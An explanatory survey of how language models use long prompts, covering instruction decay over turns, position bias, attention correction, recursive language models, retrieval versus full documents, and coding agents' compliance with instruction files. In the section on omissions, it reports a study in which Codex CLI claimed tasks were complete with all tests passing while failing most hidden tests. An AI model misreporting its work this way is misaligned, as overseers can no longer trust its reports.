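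The average drop was 38% when the user gave three rules at the start, and 63% when the user gave one at the start and added two later. Part of the larger drop is inevitable, because the answers have to satisfy only one rule at first but three by the end. However, by the end the models also did worse than models given all three rules at once.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall, with drops of up to 12% for a single rule, 25% for three rules given at the start and 40% for rules added over time. The paper's summary mixes these figures with the averages. None of the models tested was its developer's flagship, so the best current models may do better.

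In another version, the user replaced the old rule with a new one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even after 40 turns. The growing amount of conversation after a rule therefore reduced compliance, as the theory of fading prompts would predict. After each replacement, however, accuracy declined faster than it had at the start. The old rules may have distracted the models, or the models may have copied the style of answers they wrote under those rules.

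Another language model judged whether each answer followed the rules. In a check of this judge, it wrongly failed 11.5% of answers written to follow a rule, but almost never passed an answer written to break one. An answer subject to three rules has to pass three such judgements, so even a perfect model might score only about 69%. The measured accuracy is therefore too low, but the judge's errors can't explain the decline over turns unless it also became stricter in later turns.

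Canaverde and colleagues also cut the oldest messages when a conversation exceeded a model's context window. If this happened often, some of the decline would be due to deleted text rather than neglect.

### When the task arrives in pieces

Users also reveal what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions for tasks such as programming and maths into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. The models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. A 2026 update puts the average loss at 33%, a far smaller improvement than Arize found for required words.

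When all the pieces came in a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the splitting itself did not cause the loss. In the conversations, the models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then keep to it when the user supplied the real details. A final message that repeated everything the user had said restored part of the lost performance.

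A buyer might ask a model for a delivery schedule and mention only in her fourth message that the warehouse closes on Fridays. By then, the model has written a schedule with three Friday deliveries. It may correct one and leave the other two, because it is now editing its own draft. This differs from the tendency to miss information in the middle of a long prompt, since the new fact is at the very end of the conversation, where models usually find information most easily.

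### Errors that cause more errors

A model's earlier answers are part of its prompt, including the wrong ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how much these errors affect later answers. The model received a table of words and their values. In every turn, the user named some of the words, and the model had to add their values to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and each step is easy.

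Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at a late turn. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history had no errors, so length contributed to the decline. Earlier errors still affected larger models, but had little effect on models that reasoned before each answer.

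Suppose a user tells a model to give every price without tax, and it follows the rule for ten messages before slipping once. The conversation now contains a price with tax, in the model's own words and closer to the end than the rule is. If the model copies that mistake in later messages, the user will think it has gradually forgotten the instruction, even though the decline started with a single error.

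The same process may account for some of the decline in *SEQUOR*, where nobody corrected the models' violations. Researchers could check by replacing each violation with an answer that follows the rule before the next turn. If accuracy then stayed level for 50 turns, the models' own errors would be the main cause, but if it still fell, distance from the instruction would be more likely. Earlier errors could also help explain why agents' performance declined with job length at about the same rate whether or not researchers padded their contexts.

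### Conversations in which models did not forget

Models do not always lose track of facts and instructions in long conversations. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models retained key facts and instructions through a chaotic 200-turn conversation much better than the researchers had expected. The same models often left out required sections or wrote too little when a single prompt contained several requirements.

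That result need not contradict the tests that found steep declines. A key fact or a standing instruction that the conversation keeps separate from other demands is easier to retain than three style rules that have to shape every answer. The results also depend on how researchers check for decline, since the models in Kruthof's experiment could restate rules they were breaking.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles follow-up messages better, but it is describing its own product. The weakness it reports in its earlier models does match the failures that Laban and colleagues found. High scores for including required words can't confirm the improvement, because that test contains only one message.

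## What makes a model use more of its prompt?

Several remedies work in tests, but most only help a model find information. The person writing the prompt can rearrange or repeat parts of it, a developer can change how the model reads, and a program can give the model small pieces of text one at a time. Researchers have tested far fewer remedies for a model that finds the right clause but ignores it, or that answers from habit.

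### Where to put the documents and the question

Reordering a prompt takes almost no effort. For inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers to put long documents "near the top of your prompt, above your query, instructions, and examples". Anthropic claims that this improves performance across all models but gives no figure there. In June 2026, it still wrote that a question at the end could improve responses "by up to 30% in tests", a maximum that may be well above the usual gain.

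Anthropic also advises asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it starts the task. This resembles the copying remedy that Du and colleagues tested, except that the whole prompt stays in the model's context. In an early test with Claude 2, better prompting raised the model's score from 0.939 to 0.961, a 36% reduction in errors.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes a change in how OpenAI's software builds the prompt, which now places text from the "instructions" field after the input. The guide reserves this field for guidance on the current request and tells developers to put reusable instructions first. This is to reduce cost, because OpenAI can reuse its processing of a prompt's beginning if that beginning stays the same between requests (prompt caching). The cheapest place for an instruction may not be where the model follows it best. The guide gives no general rule about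 where documents should go. An OpenAI help article recommends putting instructions at the beginning.

Google's *Prompt design strategies* says only that the order of the content "can sometimes affect the response" and suggests trying several orders. According to the website Tabbit, Google's documentation for Gemini 3 recommends placing questions after the data, as Anthropic does.

The order of the documents among themselves seems to matter less than the order in which documents, instructions and questions appear, at least in short prompts. Cuconasu and colleagues found that, in such prompts, careful ordering of the documents worked little better than random shuffling.

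### Repeating the whole prompt

Because of the causal mask, a model processes documents without access to the question that follows them. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tried sending the entire prompt twice in a row, so that the model could use the question while processing the second copy of the documents.

Three Google researchers tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on exam questions, maths problems and two list tasks, telling the models not to reason first. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. The researchers used a lenient threshold for significance, but chance would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

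Repeating the prompt helped most on the list tasks. In one, which asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21.3% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.3% with two. On multiple-choice questions, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, which fits the explanation. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of two copies did not help, so the gains did not come from the extra length.

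Repeating only the question appears to help much less. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no effect on three sets of reading questions. Liu and colleagues found little benefit when they put the question both before and after a set of Wikipedia passages.

When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in five comparisons, worsened them in one and made no clear difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because a model's reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt. Repetition is less useful today because several of Anthropic's newest models always have reasoning switched on, though they may skip it for easy questions, and OpenAI tells developers who used no reasoning with earlier models to choose the "low" reasoning setting.

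Repetition doubles the length of the prompt. It mostly did not slow the models down, because they process input tokens in parallel, but the Claude models took longer on the longest requests. The tests used short questions and lists, not long documents, so they don't show whether pasting the buyer's 40-page brief twice would help. Two copies would fit well within a million-token window, but the second would repeat every misleading paragraph.

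### Correcting attention for position

Anyone who can change a model's internal calculations can try to correct its attention directly. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) first examined questions that Vicuna 7B, a small open model, got wrong when the right passage was in the middle of a set of 20. On average, the passages at the two ends received the most attention, even after the researchers shuffled the passages. For 74% of these questions, the passage that most resembled the model's answer was among the half that received more attention.

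The researchers assumed that a passage's attention is a simple sum:

attention to a passage in place k = relevance of the passage + bias of place k + noise

If this is right, two places should rank the same way whichever passage stands in them. This was true of 83% of the comparisons they checked, while chance would give about 50%. Two passages should also rank the same way wherever they stand, which was true of 72%. The sum is therefore a rough approximation, but it gives a way to remove the bias:

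1. Put the same dummy passage in each place in turn and record how much attention it gets there.
2. Subtract the dummy's attention from the attention that the real passage gets in the same place. The bias cancels out, which leaves the real passage's relevance minus a constant.
3. Use softmax to turn these differences into shares that add up to 1. A setting called the temperature controls how much the most relevant passages dominate.
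4. Scale the attention to the tokens in each passage up or down until the passage has its share. The total attention to all the passages stays the same.

Suppose the first passage gets 9 units of attention and the tenth gets 5, while the dummy gets 8 when placed first and 2 when placed tenth. Subtracting the dummy's attention leaves 1 and 3, so the tenth passage is more relevant even though it received less attention.

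Hsieh and colleagues tested the method by placing the right passage in the middle of 20 and ranking them all by attention. Raw attention ranked the right passage in the top three for 20.5% of the questions, not much better than the 15% expected from a random order. Corrected attention did so for 68.3%. The model's attention had evidently responded to the passage's relevance, but the position bias had hidden that response.

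They then used the corrected attention to answer questions. When the passage containing the answer was in the middle of the prompt, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points across two small models and two sets of questions. This supports the idea that too little attention causes some of the failures to find information. The test is incomplete because the correction changes the attention to every passage at once, and no control gave an irrelevant passage the same boost.

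The method needs roughly one extra run of the model for each passage in the prompt. Customers of commercial models can't use it because they have no access to the attention weights. Hsieh and colleagues also warn that a preference for the beginning and end of the prompt may be useful when documents tend to have their most important text there.

### Why one round of sorting was not enough

Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, reorders the documents in the prompt without directly adjusting the attention weights. The software measures how much attention each document gets when the model writes the first token of its answer, then sorts the documents so that those with the most attention come last. It repeats this process, typically for five rounds, and each round makes the user wait longer.

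*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one round of sorting would do as well if the software first corrected the measurements for position. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper, which the human authors reviewed and lightly edited.

The system estimated the bias from the prompt itself. Nearly all of the roughly 166 documents in each prompt were irrelevant, so differences in the attention they received should mostly reflect their positions. The system set aside the documents with the most attention, because one of them was probably the right one, and fitted a curve to the rest. It then corrected the attention measurements by subtracting the curve for one model and dividing by it for the other. The table shows the percentage of 600 questions that each model answered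 correctly with prompts of about 28,000 tokens.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round with correction | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

The correction made no difference to the first model because a single uncorrected round had already moved the right document to within about one place of the end, on average. It helped the second model, which strongly favours the end of the prompt, but closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five.

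The study did not test why the rest of the gap remained. One plausible reason is that a correction can only adjust the model's attention from the first round. If the model hardly responded to a distant document, subtracting the bias cannot supply the missing signal. Sorting may move that document a little closer to the end, where the model responds to it more strongly in the next round. Repeated measurements could also reduce random errors.

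The estimated curve may also have been inaccurate. Measuring the bias with a dummy passage, as Hsieh and colleagues did, might close more of the gap, so the experiment does not rule out every form of correction. However, the corrected method fell well short even though Tang and colleagues chose the settings on the same questions they used for the final scores, which probably inflated its results.

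Their research review describes two newer methods from 2025. One ranks documents by how the question changes the model's attention, and needs only two runs of the model. The other changes the attention weights of the first tokens in the prompt, which its developers think contribute to the U-shape.

### Training with the answer in any position

A developer can also train a model on examples in which the answer may be anywhere in the prompt. *Never Lost in the Middle* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 13-billion-parameter Chinese model. The model had to restate the question, list the numbers of the passages that contained the evidence, and then answer.

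The examples' maximum lengths were spread evenly from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the researchers shuffled the passages in half of the examples. For 70% of the questions, the wrong passages came from a search engine, so they resembled the right ones. In 5% of the examples, no passage contained the answer and the model had to say it did not know. The set had about 90,000 examples, including general ones meant to preserve the model's other skills.

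The trained model then had to identify which passage matched a summary. It scored about 99% whether the right passage was 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th, while most of the other open models did much worse by the time the passage was 10th. In a separate test with several documents per question, shuffling the first ten documents lowered the trained model's score by 3.7 points, compared with 17.3 for ChatGLM2-6B-32K.

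He and colleagues also left out parts of the training to see what each contributed. The score for questions on several documents measures how closely the model's wording matches a reference answer.

| Training | Questions on several documents | Identifying the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context window only | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Also multi-document examples, answer only | 37.8 | 1.3 |
| Also listing the passage numbers | 38.8 | 98.0 |
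| Also restating the question | 44.6 | 98.5 |

Most of the gain in question answering came from the examples, and restating the question added about six points. Listing passage numbers made almost no difference to question answering, but it accounts for nearly the whole score in the other test. In that test, the model has to pick out a passage, which the listing step trains it to do, so the 99% score may partly reflect practice with this kind of answer.

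The benefits did not extend to every task. On questions about a single long document, the model scored 34.4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 61.2. He and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are smaller on tasks that depend less on picking out the right passage.

Prompting models to list the numbers of the relevant passages before answering, without training them to do so, lowered five of six scores, including GPT-3.5-Turbo's score for identifying the passage, which fell from 77.0 to 63.9. Adding a search step to a prompt can therefore make a model worse. This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's advice to ask for quotes, because the models date from 2023 and listing passage numbers is not the same as quoting text.

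### Selecting passages first

Another approach is to give the model only relevant excerpts, which helped every model in the Chroma report. But the researchers already knew which excerpts were relevant. A real system has to choose them and may leave out the one that matters, so the model never receives it. If the buyer's system searches the brief for "yoghurt" and "cancel", it may return the general rule on page 3 and miss the clause on page 27, which mentions only refrigerated goods.

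In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave an agent based on GPT-5 a search tool that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. Selecting passages this way helped on collections of 1,000 documents, which were far too long for GPT-5 to read directly, and the agent answered 51% of a set of research questions about them. Selection did worse than reading everything on OOLONG, where the answer depends on almost every line. The agent scored 38%, while GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the full text.

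### Keeping the prompt outside the model

The main proposal in the paper is a system in which the model can inspect any part of the prompt but never receives the whole text at once. It works as follows:

1. The software stores the prompt in a Python programming session. The model receives only basic information, such as the prompt's length, its first few words and how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code, for example to search for a word, print a page or divide the text into pieces.
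3. The session runs the code and shows the model only a short part of the output, so the model's own context stays small.
4. The code can send pieces of the text to another language model with a question, as many times as necessary, and store the replies.
5. The model keeps writing code until it has stored a final answer, which the software returns to the user.

The recursion depth limits how many levels of model calls the system can make. At depth 0, the code can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths it can call another recursive system, which can divide its piece of text further.

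For the buyer, the code could split the brief into 40 pages, call the model on each page separately to check whether it affects cancelling a yoghurt order, and collect the pages that do. The refrigerated-goods clause would then no longer be in the middle of a long prompt. But a clause that depends on a definition on another page might be harder to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four tasks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files, with up to 4.2 million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus has research questions to answer from 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. The OOLONG prompts have 131,000 tokens. In OOLONG-Pairs, which the researchers created, the model has to compare almost every pair of entries in a 32,000-token prompt. A list of 1,000 entries, for example, contains 499,500 pairs.

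The table gives the scores with GPT-5 as the main model and, where available, the average cost per question. The recursive systems used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for their calls.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 (too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent with word search | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
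| Agent that summarises as its window fills | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

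On the first two tasks, most of the gain seems to come from keeping the prompt outside the model. OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive system at depth 1 when it could read the prompt from a file, but scored only 18% and 0% when the prompt went straight into the model.

Calls to other models matter more when the answer depends on most of the text. The best evidence is OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing even though the prompts easily fit in its context window. The test has only 20 questions, but a rise from 0.1 to 58 or more is too large to be due to chance. The 12-point gain on OOLONG is less certain because it amounts to about six of 50 questions.

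### When the recursive system costs more or does worse

On OOLONG, the recursive system cost three times as much per question as GPT-5 alone at depth 1, and nearly eight times as much at depth 2. Costs varied widely. The typical run was cheaper than a direct call to the model, but a few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer raised the average. The tested version also made its calls one after another, which can be slow.

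Models that are worse at writing code benefit less. The open model Qwen3-Coder's score on CodeQA fell from 66% at depth 0 to 44% at depth 3. On OOLONG, its score rose from 36% for the model alone to 48% at depth 1, then dropped to 26% at depth 2. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and at greater depths every system it called could make the same mistake.

Splitting a problem into pieces can also be the wrong approach. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that each require a long chain of connected steps. The recursive system raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered the maths score from 26.0% to 5.6% and the computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. With added hints on how to divide the problems, the system beat GPT-5.2 alone in every subject. The main comparison doesn't test GPT-5.2 alone with the same hints, so some of the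 system's advantage may have come from the hints.

The recursive system may not be worthwhile for short prompts. In tests at different lengths, it was consistently better than GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may gain less from the system.

None of the four tasks tests whether the system finds a fact that nobody asked about. If the buyer asks for an email that moves her delivery date, the code may never search for notice periods. A broad question about every page might catch the problem, but the model would have to generate that question itself.

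### Which remedy for which failure?

Most of the evidence on failures other than not finding the item comes from small studies or older models. These studies tested Du and colleagues' copying step, Longpre and colleagues' swapped-name training, Jo's prompt for the car wash question, Epstein and colleagues' repeated instructions, and Xiang's attention boost.

The table combines these results with the ones above. A dash means that none of these studies tested the remedy against that failure.

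| Remedy | Does not find the item | Finds it but does not use it | Answers from training patterns | Follows an instruction, then drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents first, question last | Developers recommend it, but the usual gain is unknown | – | – | – |
| Ordering the passages | Large gains in some older models, little in others | – | – | – |
| Repeating the whole prompt | Large gains on short lists without reasoning | – | – | – |
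| Repeating the instructions | – | – | – | Average gain of 22 points in older models |
| Setting out the situation first | – | – | From 0% to 85% on one question | – |
| Copying the evidence into a new prompt | Fails if the copy leaves the item out | From 35.5% to 66.7% on maths in one small model | – | – |
| Calibrating attention | Gains of 6 to 15 points for passages in the middle | – | – | – |
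| Raising attention to an instruction | – | – | – | Helps small models keep to one instruction |
| Training with the answer in any position | About 99% at every position tested | – | – | – |
| Training on passages with swapped names | – | – | Almost no memorised answers in one older model | – |
| Selecting passages first | Helps when a few passages contain the answer | – | – | – |
| Recursive language model | Large gains on very long inputs | Possible, but the tests do not separate this from finding | – | – |

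## What can the writer of a long prompt rely on?

A current model will usually use a clearly stated fact, but including the fact in the prompt doesn't show that the model used it in a particular answer. In most recent comparisons, models answered more questions correctly from whole documents than from retrieved passages, at a much higher cost. Instruction files change how coding agents work, but agents still fail to follow many of the rules in them. A writer can test whether an important clause affects the answer by removing it and comparing the results. If a single breach of a rule would be serious, something outside the prompt has to enforce it.

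### Why omissions are hard to see

A reader can't tell from an answer alone that the model ignored a clause in the prompt. If a model overlooks the clause on refrigerated goods in a buyer's 40-page brief, it may tell her "You can cancel free of charge until 1 November", which would be correct if the brief had no such clause. She would have to check the brief to find the mistake, but she used a model to avoid reading all of it. Similarly, a doctor reading a summary of a long case history can question an odd drug dose, but she can't tell from the summary that an allergy was left out.

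The software consultancy Thoughtworks warns that an agent can write fluent, confident responses even when it is using its context poorly. Similarly, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a developer without other checks may never notice that the agent missed a standing rule.

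The agent's own report can be misleading too. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents tasks in small software projects and scored them with tests they could not see. Adding a one-page rules file cut the score of OpenAI's Codex CLI from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but it failed more than half of the hidden ones. Two rules in the file clashed by accident, and Codex CLI followed the one that added a requirement to the task, while the other agents kept to the task as written, so this wasn't neglect in the ordinary sense. Still, someone who read only the report would have missed the problem.

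A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the right passage. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite the lines that supported each answer. In a test with two relevant sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 64.6% of the time and the supporting one only 21.4%. A model may use a sentence without citing it, so these figures don't measure neglect directly, but they do show that a reader can't assume the cited lines include everything relevant.

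### Supply everything, or select first?

In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) recalls the hope, strongest in late 2024, that developers could put everything in the context and let the model find what was relevant. The best argument for including everything is that a search step can leave out the clause that matters. The argument for selecting text first is that every extra page costs money and may distract the model.

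In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 162 questions about the safe use of three factory machines. The models received either the text of all three machines' manuals or a few passages found by searching by meaning or by keyword. Another language model marked the answers against ones that experts had approved. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

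| Model | All manuals | Search by meaning | Search by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.9 | 67.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.4 | 63.6 | 59.3 |

Across both models, 73.1% of answers were correct with the full manuals and 65.4% with the better search, but the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question. Not all of the errors with the full manuals were neglect, because the question set also drew on safety regulations that the prompts left out, and manuals convey some details in diagrams. The study didn't test supplying only the manual for the machine in question, which would have cut the cost without splitting a document.

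Banerjee and colleagues made a similar comparison with larger models. Each question was about one research paper and identified it by an author's surname or a few words of its title. The models received either that paper and ten others in full, or paragraphs retrieved from the same 11 papers. A language model graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average marks.

| Model | All 11 papers | Best retrieval method |
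|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.539 |

All five models did better with the full papers, but they all answered the same 38 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5's advantage was about two questions.

Retrieval can find some of the facts a question needs and miss others. In another experiment, they searched 609 news articles for the answers to questions that each needed two to four facts. The top ten passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%.

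Retrieval did better in a study of patient records, *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025). The study gave models either a patient's full notes, up to 131,000 tokens, or selected excerpts. The excerpts worked better overall, but worse for questions that required following the patient's history over time. The study used open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, which probably handle long prompts less well than the larger models in the other study. Its search was also more careful, matching both keywords and meaning, ranking the results a second time and putting them in date order.

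The order of the passages may account for part of that success. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which retrieved passages gave better results than the full document when they stayed in their original order.

These results favour supplying the whole document when it fits easily in the window and the model is strong. The buyer's brief, at roughly 25,000 tokens, would cost about two cents to process at the price Hamilton and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 mini. A hospital with millions of notes or a company with thousands of contracts has to select which ones to include. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), which describes a system for checking compliance with regulations, proposes starting with passages and reading the full document when the expected gain in evidence outweighs the delay and cost.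 This is difficult because the system has to estimate the value of pages it hasn't read.

### Do coding agents follow project files?

Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software adds to the prompt at the start of each session. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2% of projects with such instructions include at least one rule, rather than only descriptions or references.

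In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help. They collected 138 real programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Four agents attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with one generated by a language model. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from better-known projects, without a file and with a generated one. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

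The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4%, and the generated files lowered it by 2% on the same tasks and by 0.5% on the others. All three changes could be due to chance. The generated files raised costs by 20% to 23% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%. Many of the files contain an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help the agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

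Neglect doesn't seem to explain the lack of improvement. On the same tasks, agents ran more tests, read more of the project and used more of its own tools when the prompt included a file, which is evidence that they took the instructions into account. Gloaguen and colleagues also report that agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. This is weaker evidence because projects that mention uv are also the ones set up to use it, so the comparison overstates the file's influence.

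Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined real use in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* and found that agents followed instructions much less often. The researchers gathered 6,541 sets of code changes that agents had made in 268 projects, along with the instruction file that applied to each. A language model wrote a small program to check each rule, and the researchers could apply 2,053 of these checks to at least one relevant change. On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the relevant changes. Few rules were near that average, because agents always followed 54.4% of the rules and never followed 37.3%.

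This split arises partly because about a quarter of the rules had only one relevant change, so they could score only 0% or 100%. But among rules with at least five relevant changes, 86.2% still fell at one extreme or the other. If agents mostly forgot rules at random, partial compliance would be much more common. This suggests that whether an agent follows a rule often depends on something about the rule or project, such as the rule's wording or a conflict with the existing code.

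The figures are rough. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that only 67 implemented their rule correctly. A common error was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which makes compliance look too low. Other programs passed a change whenever they found nothing to check, which makes compliance look too high. Many rules also leave no trace in the finished code. An instruction to run a code style checker is clear, but the code doesn't show whether the agent followed it.

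Agents in this study may have broken rules for reasons other than neglect. Voria and colleagues knew which file was in the project, but not exactly what was in the agent's context window when it wrote the code. The software may have dropped the rule when summarising a long session, or the developer may have asked for something different. Thoughtworks begins its guide with a similar story, in which an agent overlooked earlier constraints during a bug fix although "the information was still there". The account does not include the agent's prompt, so readers can't confirm this. To establish neglect in a deployed system, an investigator would need a saved copy of what the application sent to the model at the step where the model went wrong.

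If an agent follows a rule, that doesn't prove the file worked, either. The agent may write code in the required style because the rest of the project uses it. To find out, the developer has to remove the rule and check whether the agent still uses that style.

### Testing one clause

The buyer can run a removal test on her brief as follows:

1. She prepares matched prompts. One contains the 90-day clause, and in the other a sentence of similar length about pallet labels replaces it, so that the length stays the same. A third version with 75 days instead of 90 should change the answer to 17 September, which a model is unlikely to produce by habit.
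2. She keeps everything else as it is in real use, including the system prompt, the other documents, the earlier conversation and the model's reasoning setting. A test on a two-page extract would show only that the model can do the task.
3. She puts the clause in several positions where it still makes sense.
4. She runs each version many times, each time in a new conversation, and records the date.

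She measures the clause's effect by subtracting the share of 2 September answers without it from the share with it. Suppose she gets these results:

| Page with the clause | Answered 2 September, clause present | Answered 2 September, clause replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 14 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 27 | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 40 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The clause clearly affects the answer, by 95 percentage points overall. But the model missed it in three of 15 runs when it was on page 27, where the supplier put it. If position made no difference, all three misses would fall on the same page about 5% of the time, so she should run page 27 again before concluding that the position caused them.

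With an agent, the developer must also make sure that no other copy of the information remains. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, deleted the instruction file from the project in every condition and supplied its text only through the prompt, so agents in the group without the text could not read it from the file.

The test also has to measure what the clause should change. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, with three runs per task with the instructions and three without. The instructions had no visible effect on how often the agents solved the tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 25 of 45 runs with them and 24 of 45 without, and Codex in 29 of 51 with them and 30 of 51 without. However, one project's instructions warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. In that project, Claude Code ran the full set an average of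 2.44 times per run with the instructions and 3.67 times without. The difference could be due to chance, since it comes from only a few tasks and Khatri looked for it after seeing the results, but it shows how an agent could use a warning without solving more tasks.

A model may also do what a rule requires without being told. If it never offers refunds by default, removing a ban on refunds from the prompt won't change its behaviour, even if the model reads the ban every time. A better test uses a case where the model would break the rule by default, such as when a customer with a sympathetic story asks for a refund one day late.

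### How much do 60 clean runs prove?

Suppose the buyer runs the page-27 version 60 times and the model gives the right date every time. The true failure rate could still be about 5%. If the model fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

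(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 runs, p is 4.9%. The table gives the limit for other numbers of runs.

| Runs, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer for all but the shortest tests. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but the test can't show that. One failure in 60 runs would raise the limit to 7.7%.

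In the invented results above, the 15 clean runs on page 1 are consistent with a failure rate of 18%, so they don't show that page 1 is safe. Someone who tries a prompt three times and gets a good answer each time has learned very little about rare failures.

The calculation also applies only to the prompt she tested. Her 60 runs all used one brief, so they are not 60 independent tests of how the model handles suppliers' briefs. The next brief may word its exception differently or include a more misleading paragraph, so she needs to test many briefs to learn about them in general. In Khatri's simulations, detecting a ten-point difference in success rates with 80% probability would take roughly 120 to 200 different tasks. A new model version or a rewritten system prompt can also change the failure rate, so she would have to repeat the test after either.

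### Which rules need a check outside the prompt?

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. If a model writes 2,000 letters a month for a company and breaks a rule in 1% of them, that is 20 letters. Hardly anyone will care if the rule sets the closing phrase, but if it limits refunds, the company may pay out 20 refunds it never meant to offer. Each added rule also makes a letter less likely to follow them all.

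A prompt is therefore a reasonable place for background information, preferences about tone, and rules whose breach somebody will notice and can easily correct, but it is a poor choice as the only protection against an irreversible or expensive action. The refund limit also belongs in the payment system, and a patient's allergy also belongs in the software that checks prescriptions. Giving a coding agent a login without permission to delete protects a customer database better than an instruction not to delete, because the restriction works whether or not the model follows the instruction.

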